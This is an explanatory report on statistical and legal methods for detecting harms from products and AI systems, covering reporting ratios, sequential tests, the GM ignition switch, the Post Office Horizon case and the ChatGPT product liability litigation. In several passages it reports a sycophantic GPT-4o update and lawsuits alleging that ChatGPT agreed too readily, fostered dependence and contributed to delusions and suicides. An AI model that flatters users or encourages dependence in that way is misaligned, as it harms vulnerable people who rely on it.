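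*The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio* (2004) traces the weakness to an older measure, the proportional mortality ratio, which epidemiologists calculated from death registries. The paper favours an odds ratio, which for system A is (20/180) ÷ (100/9,700), or about 10.8. This ratio uses the other complaints as a stand-in for exposure, so it comes close to the true relative risk if A's users are as likely as anyone else to complain about other things, which in this example they are not.

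*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) recommends calling such a result a "signal of disproportionate reporting" and never a risk. Specialists should then check whether the reaction is already known and read the individual reports for evidence of a cause. The method is best at finding rare, serious reactions that are usually caused by drugs. An equivalent method for chatbots would have more trouble detecting harms such as depression or insomnia, which many people have anyway.

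Researchers often do not follow up on suspected reactions. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024) found no later study confirming any of 56 newly suspected reactions to 24 drugs. It also describes two attempts to compare reporting ratios with better evidence. One covered 125 adverse effects of six drugs and found only a weak correlation with the results of systematic reviews. The other found a significant correlation, but its 15 drug–reaction pairs had all already prompted action by regulators. *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024) warns that misinterpreted analyses cause unjustified alarm and make true signals harder to distinguish from noise.

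### Small counts and repeated looks

Ratios are least reliable when there are few reports. Suppose system B has drawn 20 reports, one of which describes a harm that appears in only 10 of the database's 10,000 reports. If B were typical, the expected number of reports of this harm would be 20 × 10 ÷ 10,000, or 0.02, so one report gives a ratio of 50. System A had 20 reports where 2.4 were expected, a ratio of 8.3. B's ratio is about six times as high, even though it is based on a single report.

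Shrinkage methods correct this by pulling ratios based on little data towards 1. *Cardiovascular Toxicities of Ibrutinib*, a study of a cancer drug, uses a simple version that adds 0.5 to both the observed and the expected number. B's ratio drops from 50 to 2.9, while A's drops only from 8.3 to 7.1. A more complex method, the multi-item gamma-Poisson shrinker, uses the spread of ratios across the whole database to estimate how far to pull each one. Cutroneo and colleagues report that its usual threshold requires the lower end of the 90% interval around the adjusted ratio to be at least 2.

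Shrinkage does not correct for repeated looks at the data. A conventional test at the 5% level raises a false alarm one time in 20 if the analyst looks once. But people who monitor reports look every week or every day, and each look is another chance for random variation to cross the threshold. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% with five evenly spaced looks at growing data and about 19% with ten, and it approaches 100% if the looks continue indefinitely.

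A sequential test checks the data repeatedly as reports arrive, using a threshold high enough to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit. Agencies already use such tests to monitor vaccines and medical devices. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) adapted them to reports about a single system, which may or may not involve AI. Two of the researchers, Jessica Dai and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, later worked on the proposal for aggregated individual reporting.

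### Testing whether one group suffers more

Drug regulators compare one product with others, whereas Dai and colleagues compare groups of people who use the same product. For each group G, they test whether

**μ_G > β × μ⁰_G**

where μ_G is the group's share of the reports, μ⁰_G is its share of the users, and β is the degree of over-representation that would be worrying. If people over 65 make up 20% of a chatbot's users and send 35% of the reports, they are over-represented by a factor of 1.75.

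Older users may suffer more harm, or they may simply be more willing to report it. To separate these explanations, the paper defines a report-to-incidence ratio, which is the number of reports divided by the number of harms. A group's over-representation equals its relative risk multiplied by the group's report-to-incidence ratio divided by everyone's. Relative risk (RR) here means the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate for all users. If the group's report-to-incidence ratio is at most b times the average, then

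**RR ≥ β/b**

If b is 1.25, the chatbot harms older users at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times as often as the average user. But b has to be estimated from information outside the reports. If it could be as high as 2, perhaps because a magazine for pensioners had run a story about the chatbot, the bound would fall to 0.875, and older users might face no extra risk.

The paper also derives a lower bound on the share of a group that has suffered harm. T and F are the rates at which harmed and unharmed members report, each expressed as a multiple of the average reporting rate for all users. If T is larger than F, the harmed share is at least (β − F)/(T − F). With β = 1.5, T = 2 and F = 1, at least half the group has suffered harm. Here too, someone has to estimate T and F separately.

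### Two ways to run the test

The simpler algorithm is a sequential Z-test. It counts the reports from each group and raises an alarm when the count reaches

**tβμ⁰_G + C√(2.07 t ln(k(2 + log₂ t)²/α))**

where t is the number of reports so far, k is the number of groups and α is the acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm about any group. The first term is the largest number of reports to expect if the group is not over-represented by more than β, and the second is a margin for chance. Setting C to 1/2 gives a strict guarantee.

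Take a group with 10% of the users, and let β = 2, k = 29 and α = 10%. An alarm requires 43 of the first 100 reports to come from the group, or 275 of the first 1,000. The required share thus falls from 43% to 27.5%, and it keeps falling towards 20% as reports accumulate. A version with a smaller C raises alarms sooner, but its guarantee is only approximate when there are few reports, so the operator has to set a minimum number of reports.

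The other algorithm treats the test as a series of bets against the assumption that the group is not over-represented by more than β. A gambler starts with $1 and bets on each new report. With the same numbers, a bet could multiply the money by 1.4 if the report comes from the group and by 0.9 if it does not. If the group sends 20% of the reports, the average result is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to make money. Ville's inequality then limits the probability that the money ever reaches $290 to at most 1 in 290. If the group sends 40% of the reports, the money grows by about 7% per report and reaches $290 after roughly 80 reports. The algorithm adjusts the size of each bet based on earlier reports.

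The gambler's $290 target includes a correction for testing many groups. An analyst who tested 29 groups separately, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm, could expect up to three false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the 10% by 29, which raises the target from $10 to $290. In this example, the analyst would need about 32 reports when testing one group, about 80 when testing 29 and about 99 when testing 115. The number of reports needed grows much more slowly than the number of groups. The correction made only a small difference in the paper's vaccine data.

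### Vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues first tried the method on myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They put the vaccine reports from VAERS in the order in which they had arrived in 2021 and tested 29 groups by age and sex. With β = 2 and α = 10%, the alarms came after these numbers of reports:

| Test | Men aged 18–29 | Males aged 12–17 |
|---|---|---|
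| Approximate Z-test | 34 (22 February) | 256 (10 May) |
| Betting test | 61 (23 March) | 241 (8 May) |
| Strict Z-test | 69 (28 March) | 530 (30 May) |

Later studies confirmed that young men were the group most affected, so the tests had identified the right group from few reports. When the researchers shuffled the reports into 100 random orders, the betting test raised an alarm by the hundredth report in about 80 of those orders, compared with about 20 for the strict Z-test.

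The dates make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers looked only at reports that mentioned myocarditis. An analyst in early 2021 would have had reason to do that only after doctors had published the first cases. The alarm at β = 2 also rests on the assumption that people without myocarditis, in any group, report it at no more than twice the overall average rate. If that holds, the alarm shows that the rate of myocarditis in the group was above zero, but not how high it was. With β raised to 3, which allows for more mistaken reports, the betting test still needed only 80 reports to flag men aged 18–29.

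The mortgage example was harder. Martinez and Kirchner had found racial disparities in American loan approvals in 2019, even after accounting for applicants' finances. Dai and colleagues took about 183,000 rejected applicants from three large lenders, divided them into 115 groups by race, sex and age, and simulated which of them would report. They wanted to find groups in which people with a healthy debt-to-income ratio were rejected at least 1.2 times as often as average.

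In the most favourable simulation, applicants with healthy finances were the most likely to report. At β = 1.2, the betting test needed 638 reports on average, and the first group it flagged had a true relative risk of 1.70. At β = 1.8, the betting test needed more than 16,000 reports, and the strict Z-test raised no alarm within 40,000 reports in any of 100 trials.

In the least favourable simulation, the applicants with the worst finances reported most, although the lender may have had good reason to reject them. With β = 1.6, the approximate Z-test raised an alarm after 271 reports, but the groups it flagged first had an average relative risk of 1.05. These groups were over-represented among the reports without having suffered much extra harm, because reporting rates differed between groups by far more than the chosen β allowed for. The betting test did better, with a relative risk of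 1.71 after 1,688 reports.

In these simulations, up to 90% of some kinds of rejected applicants reported. Real rates would probably be far lower. Lower rates would delay an alarm but would not distort the result if every group's reporting fell in the same proportion.

### Where the method fails

The method depends on knowing who uses the system. American lenders have to publish data on their applicants, but a chatbot company may not know its users' age or race, and outsiders know even less. Errors in these estimates distort the result. If people over 65 make up 30% of the chatbot's users rather than the assumed 20%, their 35% of the reports is an over-representation of less than 1.2. When two groups are equally over-represented, both algorithms also tend to find the larger one first.

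Reporting must also be reasonably stable. The basic model assumes that each report arrives independently from the same pool of people, which is false if a law firm files hundreds for its clients in one week. Dai and colleagues note that other sequential tests can relax this assumption. No test based on the reports alone can distinguish an increase in harm to a group from an increase in how much of that harm the group reports.

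Comparing groups will not reveal a fault that harms every group equally. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 reached nearly everyone, so each group's share of the complaints might have stayed close to its share of the users while the total rose sharply. Vaccine monitors usually compare reports with the historical rate of a symptom, which can reveal a general rise, though publicity can cause one too. Groups can also be defined by something other than demographics. Dai and colleagues suggest comparing batches of a medicine to detect manufacturing faults. For AI, the groups could be model versions or people whose sessions had been idle for over an hour. Grouping by idle time would have isolated one of the Claude Code faults of 2026, but only if somebody had thought to record it before the reports came in.

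The same is true of the harm itself. Every method described so far counts reports in a category that someone has already defined, and better statistics will not help if that category is wrong.

### The GM ignition switch

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several other General Motors (GM) cars turned too easily. A driver's knee could knock the key from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving. This cut the engine, power steering and power brakes, and disabled the airbags. GM began to recall the cars in February 2014. By June 2015, its compensation fund had approved 114 claims for deaths.

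The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, had received reports of the fault since 2003. Manufacturers had to sort their reports into 24 categories, although an average vehicle has over 15,000 parts, and the agency's contractors sorted drivers' complaints. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) shows where some very similar accounts ended up:

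| Date | Account | Category |
|---|---|---|
| September 2003 | An Ion's engine cut out three times when the driver's knee hit the keys | Headlight switch; unknown or other |
| March 2005 | A GM employee's Cobalt stalled on a highway when a knee hit the key holder | Engine and engine cooling |
| February 2007 | A GM bulletin to dealers described keys turning by accident | Steering |
| May 2007 | A GM employee's Pontiac Solstice switched off when a knee hit the key ring | Electrical |

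Scattering reports like this can hide even a strong pattern. Suppose the switch accounts for 30 of the 1,000 reports about one car model, or 3%, but only 0.3% of the reports about other cars. The switch would have a PRR of 10 if it had its own category. If staff instead spread the 30 reports evenly over five broad categories, six might go to "engine", which already holds 15% of the reports about every model. The PRR for that category would be 15.6% to 15%, or 1.04, which is too low to draw attention.

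The agency noticed that airbags were failing to deploy. In November 2007 a panel considered investigating the Cobalt and the Ion, but declined after one of its airbag investigators found that such complaints were about as common for similar cars. In 2010 a staff member reopened the question but dropped it because the complaint rate was falling. In a 2011 analysis of 22 vehicles with possible airbag problems, the Cobalt ranked 15th for consumer complaints but fourth for deaths and second for injuries.

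These comparisons used too broad a category. Airbags are designed not to deploy in many crashes, so a count of airbags that did not deploy mixes faults with normal operation. A count of crashes in which the airbags did not deploy and the key was in "accessory" would have been much more informative. The agency did not see the need for such a count because, as the National Law Review explains, it did not realise that the airbags had no power in that position.

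By February 2007, a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal Cobalt crash had found five complaints on NHTSA's website about Cobalts switching off on the road, and had concluded that the key position probably stopped the airbags from deploying. GM passed the trooper's report to NHTSA but coded the death as involving none of the listed vehicle systems. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the file and missed the connection. In April 2014, NHTSA's acting head told Congress that the agency had examined the available information several times without finding enough evidence of a defect, and that GM had held critical information (Friedman, 2014, *The GM Ignition Switch Recall*). A year later the agency admitted that it had "discounted or not fully investigated" other people's explanations, according to IndustryWeek's *US Auto Regulator Admits Failures in GM Ignition Switch Case*.

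GM made a similar mistake with more information. Its engineers knew from the start that the cars could stall, but did not class this as a safety problem. They reasoned that a driver could still steer to the side of the road, according to a passage from GM's internal investigation quoted by the Center for Auto Safety (2014). Valukas (2014), in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, told the Senate that the engineers who investigated the stalls in 2004 and 2005 did not know that the airbags would also fail, so they debated whether a repair was worth the cost.

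In 2006 the engineer responsible for the switch approved a stronger version without changing the part number. The accident record improved markedly from the 2008 model year, but this clue confused investigators for years because they believed that all the cars had the same switch. In 2013 an expert working for a victim's lawyer took the switches apart and showed that they were different. When an AI company updates a model and keeps the name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, outsiders face the same difficulty because they can't sort reports by version.

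Hurried screening and poor statistical methods added to the delay caused by bad categories. By 2014 one NHTSA employee was screening about 330 complaints a day, often in seconds, and setting aside about 90% of them. The Inspector General also found that the agency had no statistical baseline for what its test results would look like without a defect, so it could not tell a real trend from chance. A baseline would not have helped much, though, with reports that staff had filed under headlights.

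### Finding harms that nobody has named

Text clustering groups reports by what people wrote, regardless of the category they selected. Software converts each report into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that reports with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm then groups reports with similar embeddings into clusters. A person reads a sample from each cluster to decide whether the reports describe one problem and, if they do, names it. Analysts can then count the reports in this new category and test it like any other.

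Clustering would probably have grouped many of the GM stall reports, because drivers kept mentioning knees, keys and key rings. It would have been less likely to connect them with the airbag reports. A person whose airbag failed in a crash would describe the impact and might never know that the key had moved. That connection required the trooper's report, data from the car's event recorder, or an engineer who knew how the airbags got their power.

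The agency already used a software filter to sort manufacturers' technical reports, and Friedman told Congress that it had recently added a language-processing tool for consumer complaints. The older filter could not read the .docx files that GM began to use in 2012, and nobody noticed until after the recall. The Inspector General identified 13 airbag reports from 2012 and 2013 that may have involved the switch, and staff had read only one of them before the recall. The filter also gave different results when staff ran it again on the same data. Its developer said this should not happen, but managers did not treat it as a problem. Anyone who relies on clustering should check that every report is included and that the clusters stay much the same when the analysis is repeated.

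Reports can have similar wording but different causes. Reports that a law firm writes from one template will form a tight cluster even if the clients' problems differ. One fault may also produce several clusters if people describe it in different languages or if it harms them in different ways. Analysts can make clusters broader or narrower by changing the settings, but no setting is right for every kind of harm.

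Clustering also creates a new version of the repeated-looks problem. An algorithm that searches thousands of reports for unusual groups will always find some, so testing a cluster on the same reports that revealed it proves very little. Analysts can avoid this by fixing the cluster's definition and then testing it on later reports. The Inspector General recommended a similar check, out-of-sample testing, for NHTSA's statistics. A sequential test that generates its own hypotheses as reports arrive would be harder to develop, and Dai and colleagues leave it to future research.

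The delusions that some ChatGPT users developed in the spring of 2025 would have suited this approach. A complaint form with boxes for wrong answers, offensive content and technical faults would have scattered those accounts across categories or left them under "other". But the accounts shared distinctive themes, such as spiritual revelations and secret knowledge, so a clustering program might well have grouped them. An analyst could then have written a definition from the April reports and used the May reports to test whether the heaviest users were over-represented.

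## How courts join separate lawsuits

Statistics can show that a harm is unusually common among the reports about a system, but the company behind the system usually holds the records that would explain why. A court can order the company to hand them over. Few injured people can afford to seek these records in court and pay experts to analyse them, so courts have developed several ways of joining claims.

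### Four ways to join claims

| Form | Who decides | What must be common | What stays individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| US class action for damages | The judge hearing the case | Common questions must outweigh individual ones | Very little: the result binds all members who do not opt out |
| Federal MDL | A panel of seven federal judges | At least one question of fact | Each lawsuit and its trial |
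| California coordination (JCCP) | A judge assigned for the purpose | A question of fact or law, and joining must serve justice | Each lawsuit |
| English group litigation order | The court, with a senior judge's consent | Common or related questions of fact or law | Each claim, though rulings on common questions bind everyone on the group's register |

Defendants can also ask for cases to be joined. OpenAI asked the federal panel to bring together twelve copyright actions from California and New York, according to the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order*. Most cases in a federal multidistrict litigation (MDL) settle or fail before it ends. Any that remain go back to their original courts for trial, unless the parties agree otherwise. In California, one judge can hear the joined cases "for all purposes", including trial. The Judicial Council of California's *Civil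 Case Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) Log* has separate columns for the judge who rules on the petition to join and the judge who then runs the cases.

California's test for joining lawsuits is easy to pass. In 1992 a trial judge refused to join 600 breast implant suits because the implants, warnings, manufacturers and injuries differed. An appeals court reversed the decision, reasoning that the lawyers could still prepare the cases better together. In 2017 another appeals court took the same view of 460 suits over Ford cars with different repair histories. An order to join suits is therefore weak evidence that the alleged harms have a common cause.

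### Why injury claims moved from class actions to MDL

A class action can decide every victim's claim in a single trial. But the committee that drafted the modern federal rule warned in 1966 that class actions would seldom suit mass accidents, because the victims' injuries and the defences to their claims would differ. Some judges certified injury classes anyway in the 1980s, when the courts had more asbestos suits than they could handle. Higher courts largely ended this practice in the 1990s.

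One of the turning points was *In re Rhone-Poulenc Rorer* (1995), which concerned people with haemophilia who contracted HIV from blood products. The manufacturers had won 12 of the first 13 trials. A class action would have put perhaps $25 billion at stake before a single jury, and the appeals court feared the manufacturers would have to settle claims they had mostly been defeating. It ordered the trial judge to undo the class. Two years later, in *Amchem Products v. Windsor*, the Supreme Court rejected a settlement for a huge class of people who had been exposed to different asbestos products for different lengths of time. Some had cancer and wanted generous payments at once, while others were healthy and needed a fund that would last for decades.

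Congress created multidistrict litigation (MDL) in 1968, after nearly 2,000 lawsuits over price-fixing by makers of electrical equipment. An MDL needs only one common question of fact, so differences between claimants don't prevent it. The panel turned down asbestos suits several times before accepting them in 1991, and breast implant suits followed in 1992. MDL became the usual way to handle mass injury claims, but it only postponed the problem that had defeated the class actions, because somebody still has to work out what each person's claim is worth, usually during settlement talks.

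### What pooling produces

A company that faces one suit can hand over its documents under a confidentiality order, settle, and make the next claimant start again. In a joined proceeding, all the claimants' lawyers work from the same documents. In the federal opioid litigation, which joined suits by thousands of cities, counties and others, the judge ordered the US Drug Enforcement Administration to produce its database of pill shipments. The database recorded 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills from 2006 to 2012. Each county could then see how many pills had reached its pharmacies and who had sent them, exposure data that no single county could have compiled.

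A determined lawyer can occasionally uncover a defect through a single lawsuit, as in the General Motors case, where one victim's expert discovered that the company had changed the ignition switch. But this usually costs too much for one claimant. If an expert analysis costs $2 million, nobody with a $200,000 claim can pay for it, but 1,000 such claimants can split the cost at $2,000 each.

Judges in large proceedings also often require a fact sheet, a standard questionnaire about when the claimant used the product, what injury followed and which doctors treated it. For a chatbot, the sheet could ask for the account name, dates and hours of use, and any earlier mental illness. Company records could supply the model version. If most of the claimants' mental health crises had begun within weeks of the same update, comparing the fact sheets would reveal a pattern that no single suit could. The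 sheets could not show how dangerous the chatbot was, because everyone who fills one in claims to have been harmed.

### Weak claims and lost control

Once a proceeding exists, adding another claim to it costs little. The largest example is the litigation over the Combat Arms earplug, which 3M and its subsidiary Aearo sold to the US military. In 2018 3M, without admitting liability, paid $9.1 million to settle the government's allegation that it had known the plug was too short to fit properly and had not disclosed this. Lawyers advertised for veterans with hearing problems, and the federal panel created an MDL in 2019. The judge let lawyers register clients on an administrative docket before paying a filing fee. By 2023 lawyers had brought about 330,000 claims, of which about 257,000 were still pending.

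The share of these claims that were weak is disputed. 3M said that military hearing tests for more than 175,000 claimants showed no hearing impairment in about 90% of them, by the American Medical Association's standard. But that standard counts hearing only up to 3,000 hertz, and loud noise usually damages hearing at higher frequencies first. The tests also don't measure tinnitus, a ringing in the ears that many claimants reported. The 90% figure therefore overstates the share of baseless claims, though it suggests that most claimants were not seriously deaf. The case against the earplug itself had some merit, since juries found for plaintiffs in 10 of the 16 trials. In August 2023, 3M agreed to pay $6 billion, or about $24,000 for each of 250,000 people, before lawyers' fees.

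In 2018 the committee that drafts the federal civil rules reported that experienced judges and lawyers usually estimated that 20% to 30% of claims in injury multidistrict litigation (MDL) were unsupportable. In some proceedings the estimate was as high as 40% or 50%. Some claimants had never used the product, some did not have the injury and some had sued too late. Nobody had audited these estimates, but they are a good reason not to use the number of lawsuits as a measure of how many people were harmed.

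People with strong claims lose some control when their lawsuits are joined with others. A few lead lawyers, whom most claimants did not hire, decide which documents to demand and which arguments to make. Claimants may refuse a settlement, but its terms can add pressure to accept. 3M could withdraw from the earplug settlement if fewer than 98% of claimants accepted it, so the lawyers had good reason to persuade nearly everyone.

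Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 16.1, which took effect on 1 December 2025, addresses both problems. Under the rule, judges in new MDLs should hold an early management conference, for which the lawyers prepare a report. The report covers whether to appoint lead lawyers, what powers they should have, and how and when the two sides will exchange information about the factual basis of their claims and defences. The judge can then set a timetable and deal quickly with claims that have no factual basis.

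Defence lawyers had wanted stricter requirements, including a firm deadline for every plaintiff to show that they had used the product and suffered the injury, but the rule sets no deadline or penalty. Judges can impose a stricter test with a *Lone Pine* order, named after a 1986 New Jersey case, which requires claimants to produce basic evidence of exposure and cause or have their claims dismissed. If the order comes before claimants have seen the company's documents, it can eliminate sound claims along with weak ones.

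Some of this vetting should be easier for chatbots than it was for earplugs. A soldier who wore the earplugs in 2005 may have no proof of it, but a chatbot company can probably confirm within minutes whether an account existed and when it was active. Proving that the chatbot caused the harm is much harder and will take more than an account log.

### The Post Office Horizon litigation

The best precedent for joining lawsuits over faulty software comes from Britain. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system built by a company that became part of Fujitsu, in thousands of branches, most of them run by self-employed sub-postmasters. When Horizon reported a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office generally treated it as the sub-postmaster's debt. Many sub-postmasters paid from their savings. The Post Office also prosecuted more than 700 people, mostly for theft, fraud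 or false accounting.

Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, had called the helpline dozens of times about shortfalls he could not explain. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000, and he fought the case alone, with no lawyer at the trial and no access to Fujitsu's records of faults. In 2007 the judge found no evidence that Horizon was to blame and ordered him to pay the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000, which bankrupted him.

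The pattern became public in 2009, when the magazine *Computer Weekly* told the stories of seven sub-postmasters with similar problems. One of them, Alan Bates, helped found a campaign group that year. In 2017 the High Court made a group litigation order, and about 555 people eventually joined, including Castleton. A commercial funder paid for the case in return for a share of any winnings.

The judge, Peter Fraser, divided the dispute into separate trials. The first, in late 2018, used six lead claimants, three chosen by each side, to settle what the contracts meant. Fraser ruled in March 2019 that the Post Office owed sub-postmasters a duty of good faith. He also ruled that, under the older standard contract, the Post Office had to prove that a shortfall was the sub-postmaster's fault. Until then, the Post Office had expected sub-postmasters to prove that they were not at fault.

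The second trial examined whether Horizon was reliable, and did not try to decide why any particular claimant's money had gone missing. Much of the evidence came from Fujitsu's internal tickets and its Known Error Log, which the Post Office had resisted disclosing. One fault was named after Dalmellington, a Scottish branch where a user tried to record an £8,000 cash delivery in 2015. The screen appeared to freeze, the user pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. This left the branch £24,000 short on paper. Fujitsu then searched its records and found 112 such events in 88 branches over five years.

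The Post Office's expert argued that bugs could hardly explain the claimants' losses, because Horizon had produced about three million sets of monthly branch accounts and even a large number of bugs would have affected only a tiny share of them. Fraser gave the calculation no weight because too many of its inputs were unsupported assumptions. An average over all branches is also a poor guide to the claimants' branches, because the claimants came forward after something had gone wrong in theirs.

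In December 2019 Fraser found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls on many occasions. He called the version in use until 2010 "not remotely robust". Its successor was slightly better but still had a significant number of bugs, and only the version introduced in 2017 was much more reliable. Fujitsu's staff could also alter a branch's records remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing, which the Post Office had denied for years.

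The two sides had settled for £57.75 million a few days before this judgment, so no court decided what had caused each claimant's losses. Legal and funding costs took about £46 million, leaving roughly £20,000 per person. The finding about the software mattered far more than the money. In 2021 the Court of Appeal relied on it to quash 39 convictions, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more. It had taken 20 years after Horizon was installed to establish that the system was at fault.

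### The ChatGPT Product Liability Cases

Joined litigation over chatbots is much newer. In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy brought together 12 suits against OpenAI from four California counties on 3 February 2026 as coordination proceeding 5431. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) had reported 13 suits the day before, probably counting one that Murphy left out because the court had no evidence of proper notice.

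The original petition covered eight suits, five of them over deaths. All eight allege harm from GPT-4o in or after April 2025, the month of the sycophantic update. The plaintiffs say OpenAI designed the chatbot to make users psychologically dependent by having it remember intimate details, imitate human empathy, agree too readily, keep conversations going and be available at all hours. They also say OpenAI tested it too little and did not warn people. Their lawyers expected to question at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, and wanted to question them once for all the cases.

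OpenAI supported joining the cases, which spares it repeated demands for the same documents and conflicting rulings. Two plaintiffs opposed it: Matthew Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide, and First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman killed by her son. Their law firm, Edelson, says on its *Artificial Intelligence* web page that its suits "are not cookie-cutter cases". The order does not give the plaintiffs' reasons, but Raine stood to lose time. His was the first suit against OpenAI over a death, filed about ten weeks before the next seven, and Murphy's order paused all the cases until a new judge took over.

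The petition describes the eight suits as involving the same version of the same product, which is doubtful because OpenAI changed GPT-4o more than once in April 2025 alone. The suits may also resemble each other partly because of how the lawyers chose their clients and worded the claims. Two organisations, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, brought seven of the eight on the same day and were already investigating dozens of other potential claims.

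No court has yet found that ChatGPT caused any of the alleged injuries. Murphy decided only that the cases were complex and suitable for joining. OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT was to blame for Adam Raine's death. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) calls the plaintiffs' motion "a partisan presentation", and the motion gives two different ages for one of the people who died.

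The proceeding has grown quickly. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that there were about two dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft in July, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more. In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved four co-lead lawyers, a liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Schulman threatened to restructure the team if its members did not cooperate. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 joined suits by 1 December. That total probably excludes most of the 30 suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, which The Guardian (2026) reported in September.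 The court does not appear to have set a trial date.

The lawsuits become less alike as the group grows. One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026) says that he talked with ChatGPT over three months. By then OpenAI had long since replaced GPT-4o as the default model, so proof of a defect in GPT-4o might not help his family. As with Horizon, the court may have to make separate findings for each version.

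A dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service affects nearly every case. OpenAI argues that it is a service, and product liability law, with its stricter standards, applies to products. In a Florida case over a different chatbot, Character.AI, a federal judge treated the app as a product because the claims concerned specific design features. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) points out that nobody programs a language model's individual answers. Plaintiffs may therefore struggle to link a harmful answer to a particular design choice, or to show that a different design would have prevented it. Internal test results could help plaintiffs do both, and joined plaintiffs are better placed to obtain and analyse those results.

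### Suits by states

State governments can also sue on behalf of the public. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main allegation is that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful, particularly to children. A state may be able to prove this from the company's public statements and internal records, without showing what caused any one person's breakdown.

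The eight October suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they should not be counted as eight independent investigations that reached the same conclusion. They have not been joined, and together with Florida's suit they will put many of the same claims before nine state courts, which may disagree. A state suit can follow a separate path even when it shares a judge with injury claims. In the federal social media litigation, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Case Management Order No. 10* kept the attorneys general's case out of the bellwether (test case) process.

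A day before the October suits, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action in federal court over OpenAI's collection of children's data. A class action may work better for data claims than for injury claims, because a company is likely to collect data from most children in much the same way.

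## Choosing which cases are tried first

Courts may start with as many as thirty candidates for bellwether trials or as few as one or two, as Song notes in *Herding Sheep-Shaped Cats (and Other Creatures)* (2025). Even fewer reach a jury, because the parties settle or drop some of the cases first. No statute or federal rule sets a method for choosing the cases. A bellwether verdict normally binds only the people in that case, but it also guides settlement talks, so an unusual case that goes first can raise or lower payments to people whose cases are very different.

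### From the full docket to a trial list

The federal social media litigation, MDL 3047, is a useful example because the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, explained each stage of the selection in public orders. In these lawsuits, young people and school districts accuse Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok of designing addictive platforms that harmed young users.

The court first needed a description of all the cases before it. In February 2024 there were roughly 225 personal-injury plaintiffs. According to the defendants' figures in the court's *Case Management Order No. 11* (2024), 13% of these plaintiffs made claims involving suicide, 23% alleged body dysmorphia (a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance) and 22% alleged sleep disorders. Nearly half were 18 or older.

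To be eligible, a plaintiff had to be suing Meta, have completed a fact sheet by the deadline, and allege an eating disorder, body dysmorphia, a sleep disorder or self-harm, including suicide. The defendants argued that if the court excluded people as outliers for not alleging addiction, it should also exclude the suicide cases, which were about as common. Judge Gonzalez Rogers kept both groups. The defendants also wanted the court to consider age and gender. The judge agreed in principle, but used these to assess whether a pool was representative, not to decide who could be in it.

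The lawyers then formed two discovery pools, one of 12 personal-injury cases and one of 12 school district cases. In discovery, each side obtains the other's documents and questions witnesses, which is too expensive to do fully for every plaintiff. Each side picked six cases for each pool and had to explain why they were representative. The judge could add up to three more to fill gaps.

Under the order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, each side could strike one case from each pool, leaving ten in each, and recommend two others for removal. The judge would then read the lawyers' letters, hear their arguments, and choose five cases from each pool for trial. A separate hearing would decide which case went first. The sequence matters because the parties may settle after one or two verdicts, and the remaining cases would then never reach a jury.

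Gonzalez Rogers narrowed the pools on 13 June 2025, as Atkins reported in *Social Media Addiction MDL Judge Picks Bellwether Trial Pool* (2025). Drugwatch's *Judge Selects First Social Media Addiction Lawsuits for Trial in Massive MDL* (2025) lists five individuals and six school districts, one more district than planned. The plaintiffs chose three of the districts and the defendants chose the other three, according to Verus' *First Bellwether Cases Selected in Social Media Addiction MDL*.

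The eligibility rules included a deadline, so the cases first chosen could represent only people who had sued by early 2024. Gonzalez Rogers had warned that the schedule might be delayed if many new cases arrived and the chosen ones no longer resembled the docket.

### Six picks a side

By April 2024, girls and women made up 80% of the personal-injury plaintiffs. The plaintiffs' lawyers proposed six female plaintiffs, and the defendants proposed three female and three male. In the court's *Case Management Order No. 13* (2024), Judge Gonzalez Rogers observed that neither side's picks reflected that proportion, but that the combined pool was 75% female. She remarked that "there is no perfect set of bellwether picks", and thought that the two sides' slants roughly cancelled out on other features too.

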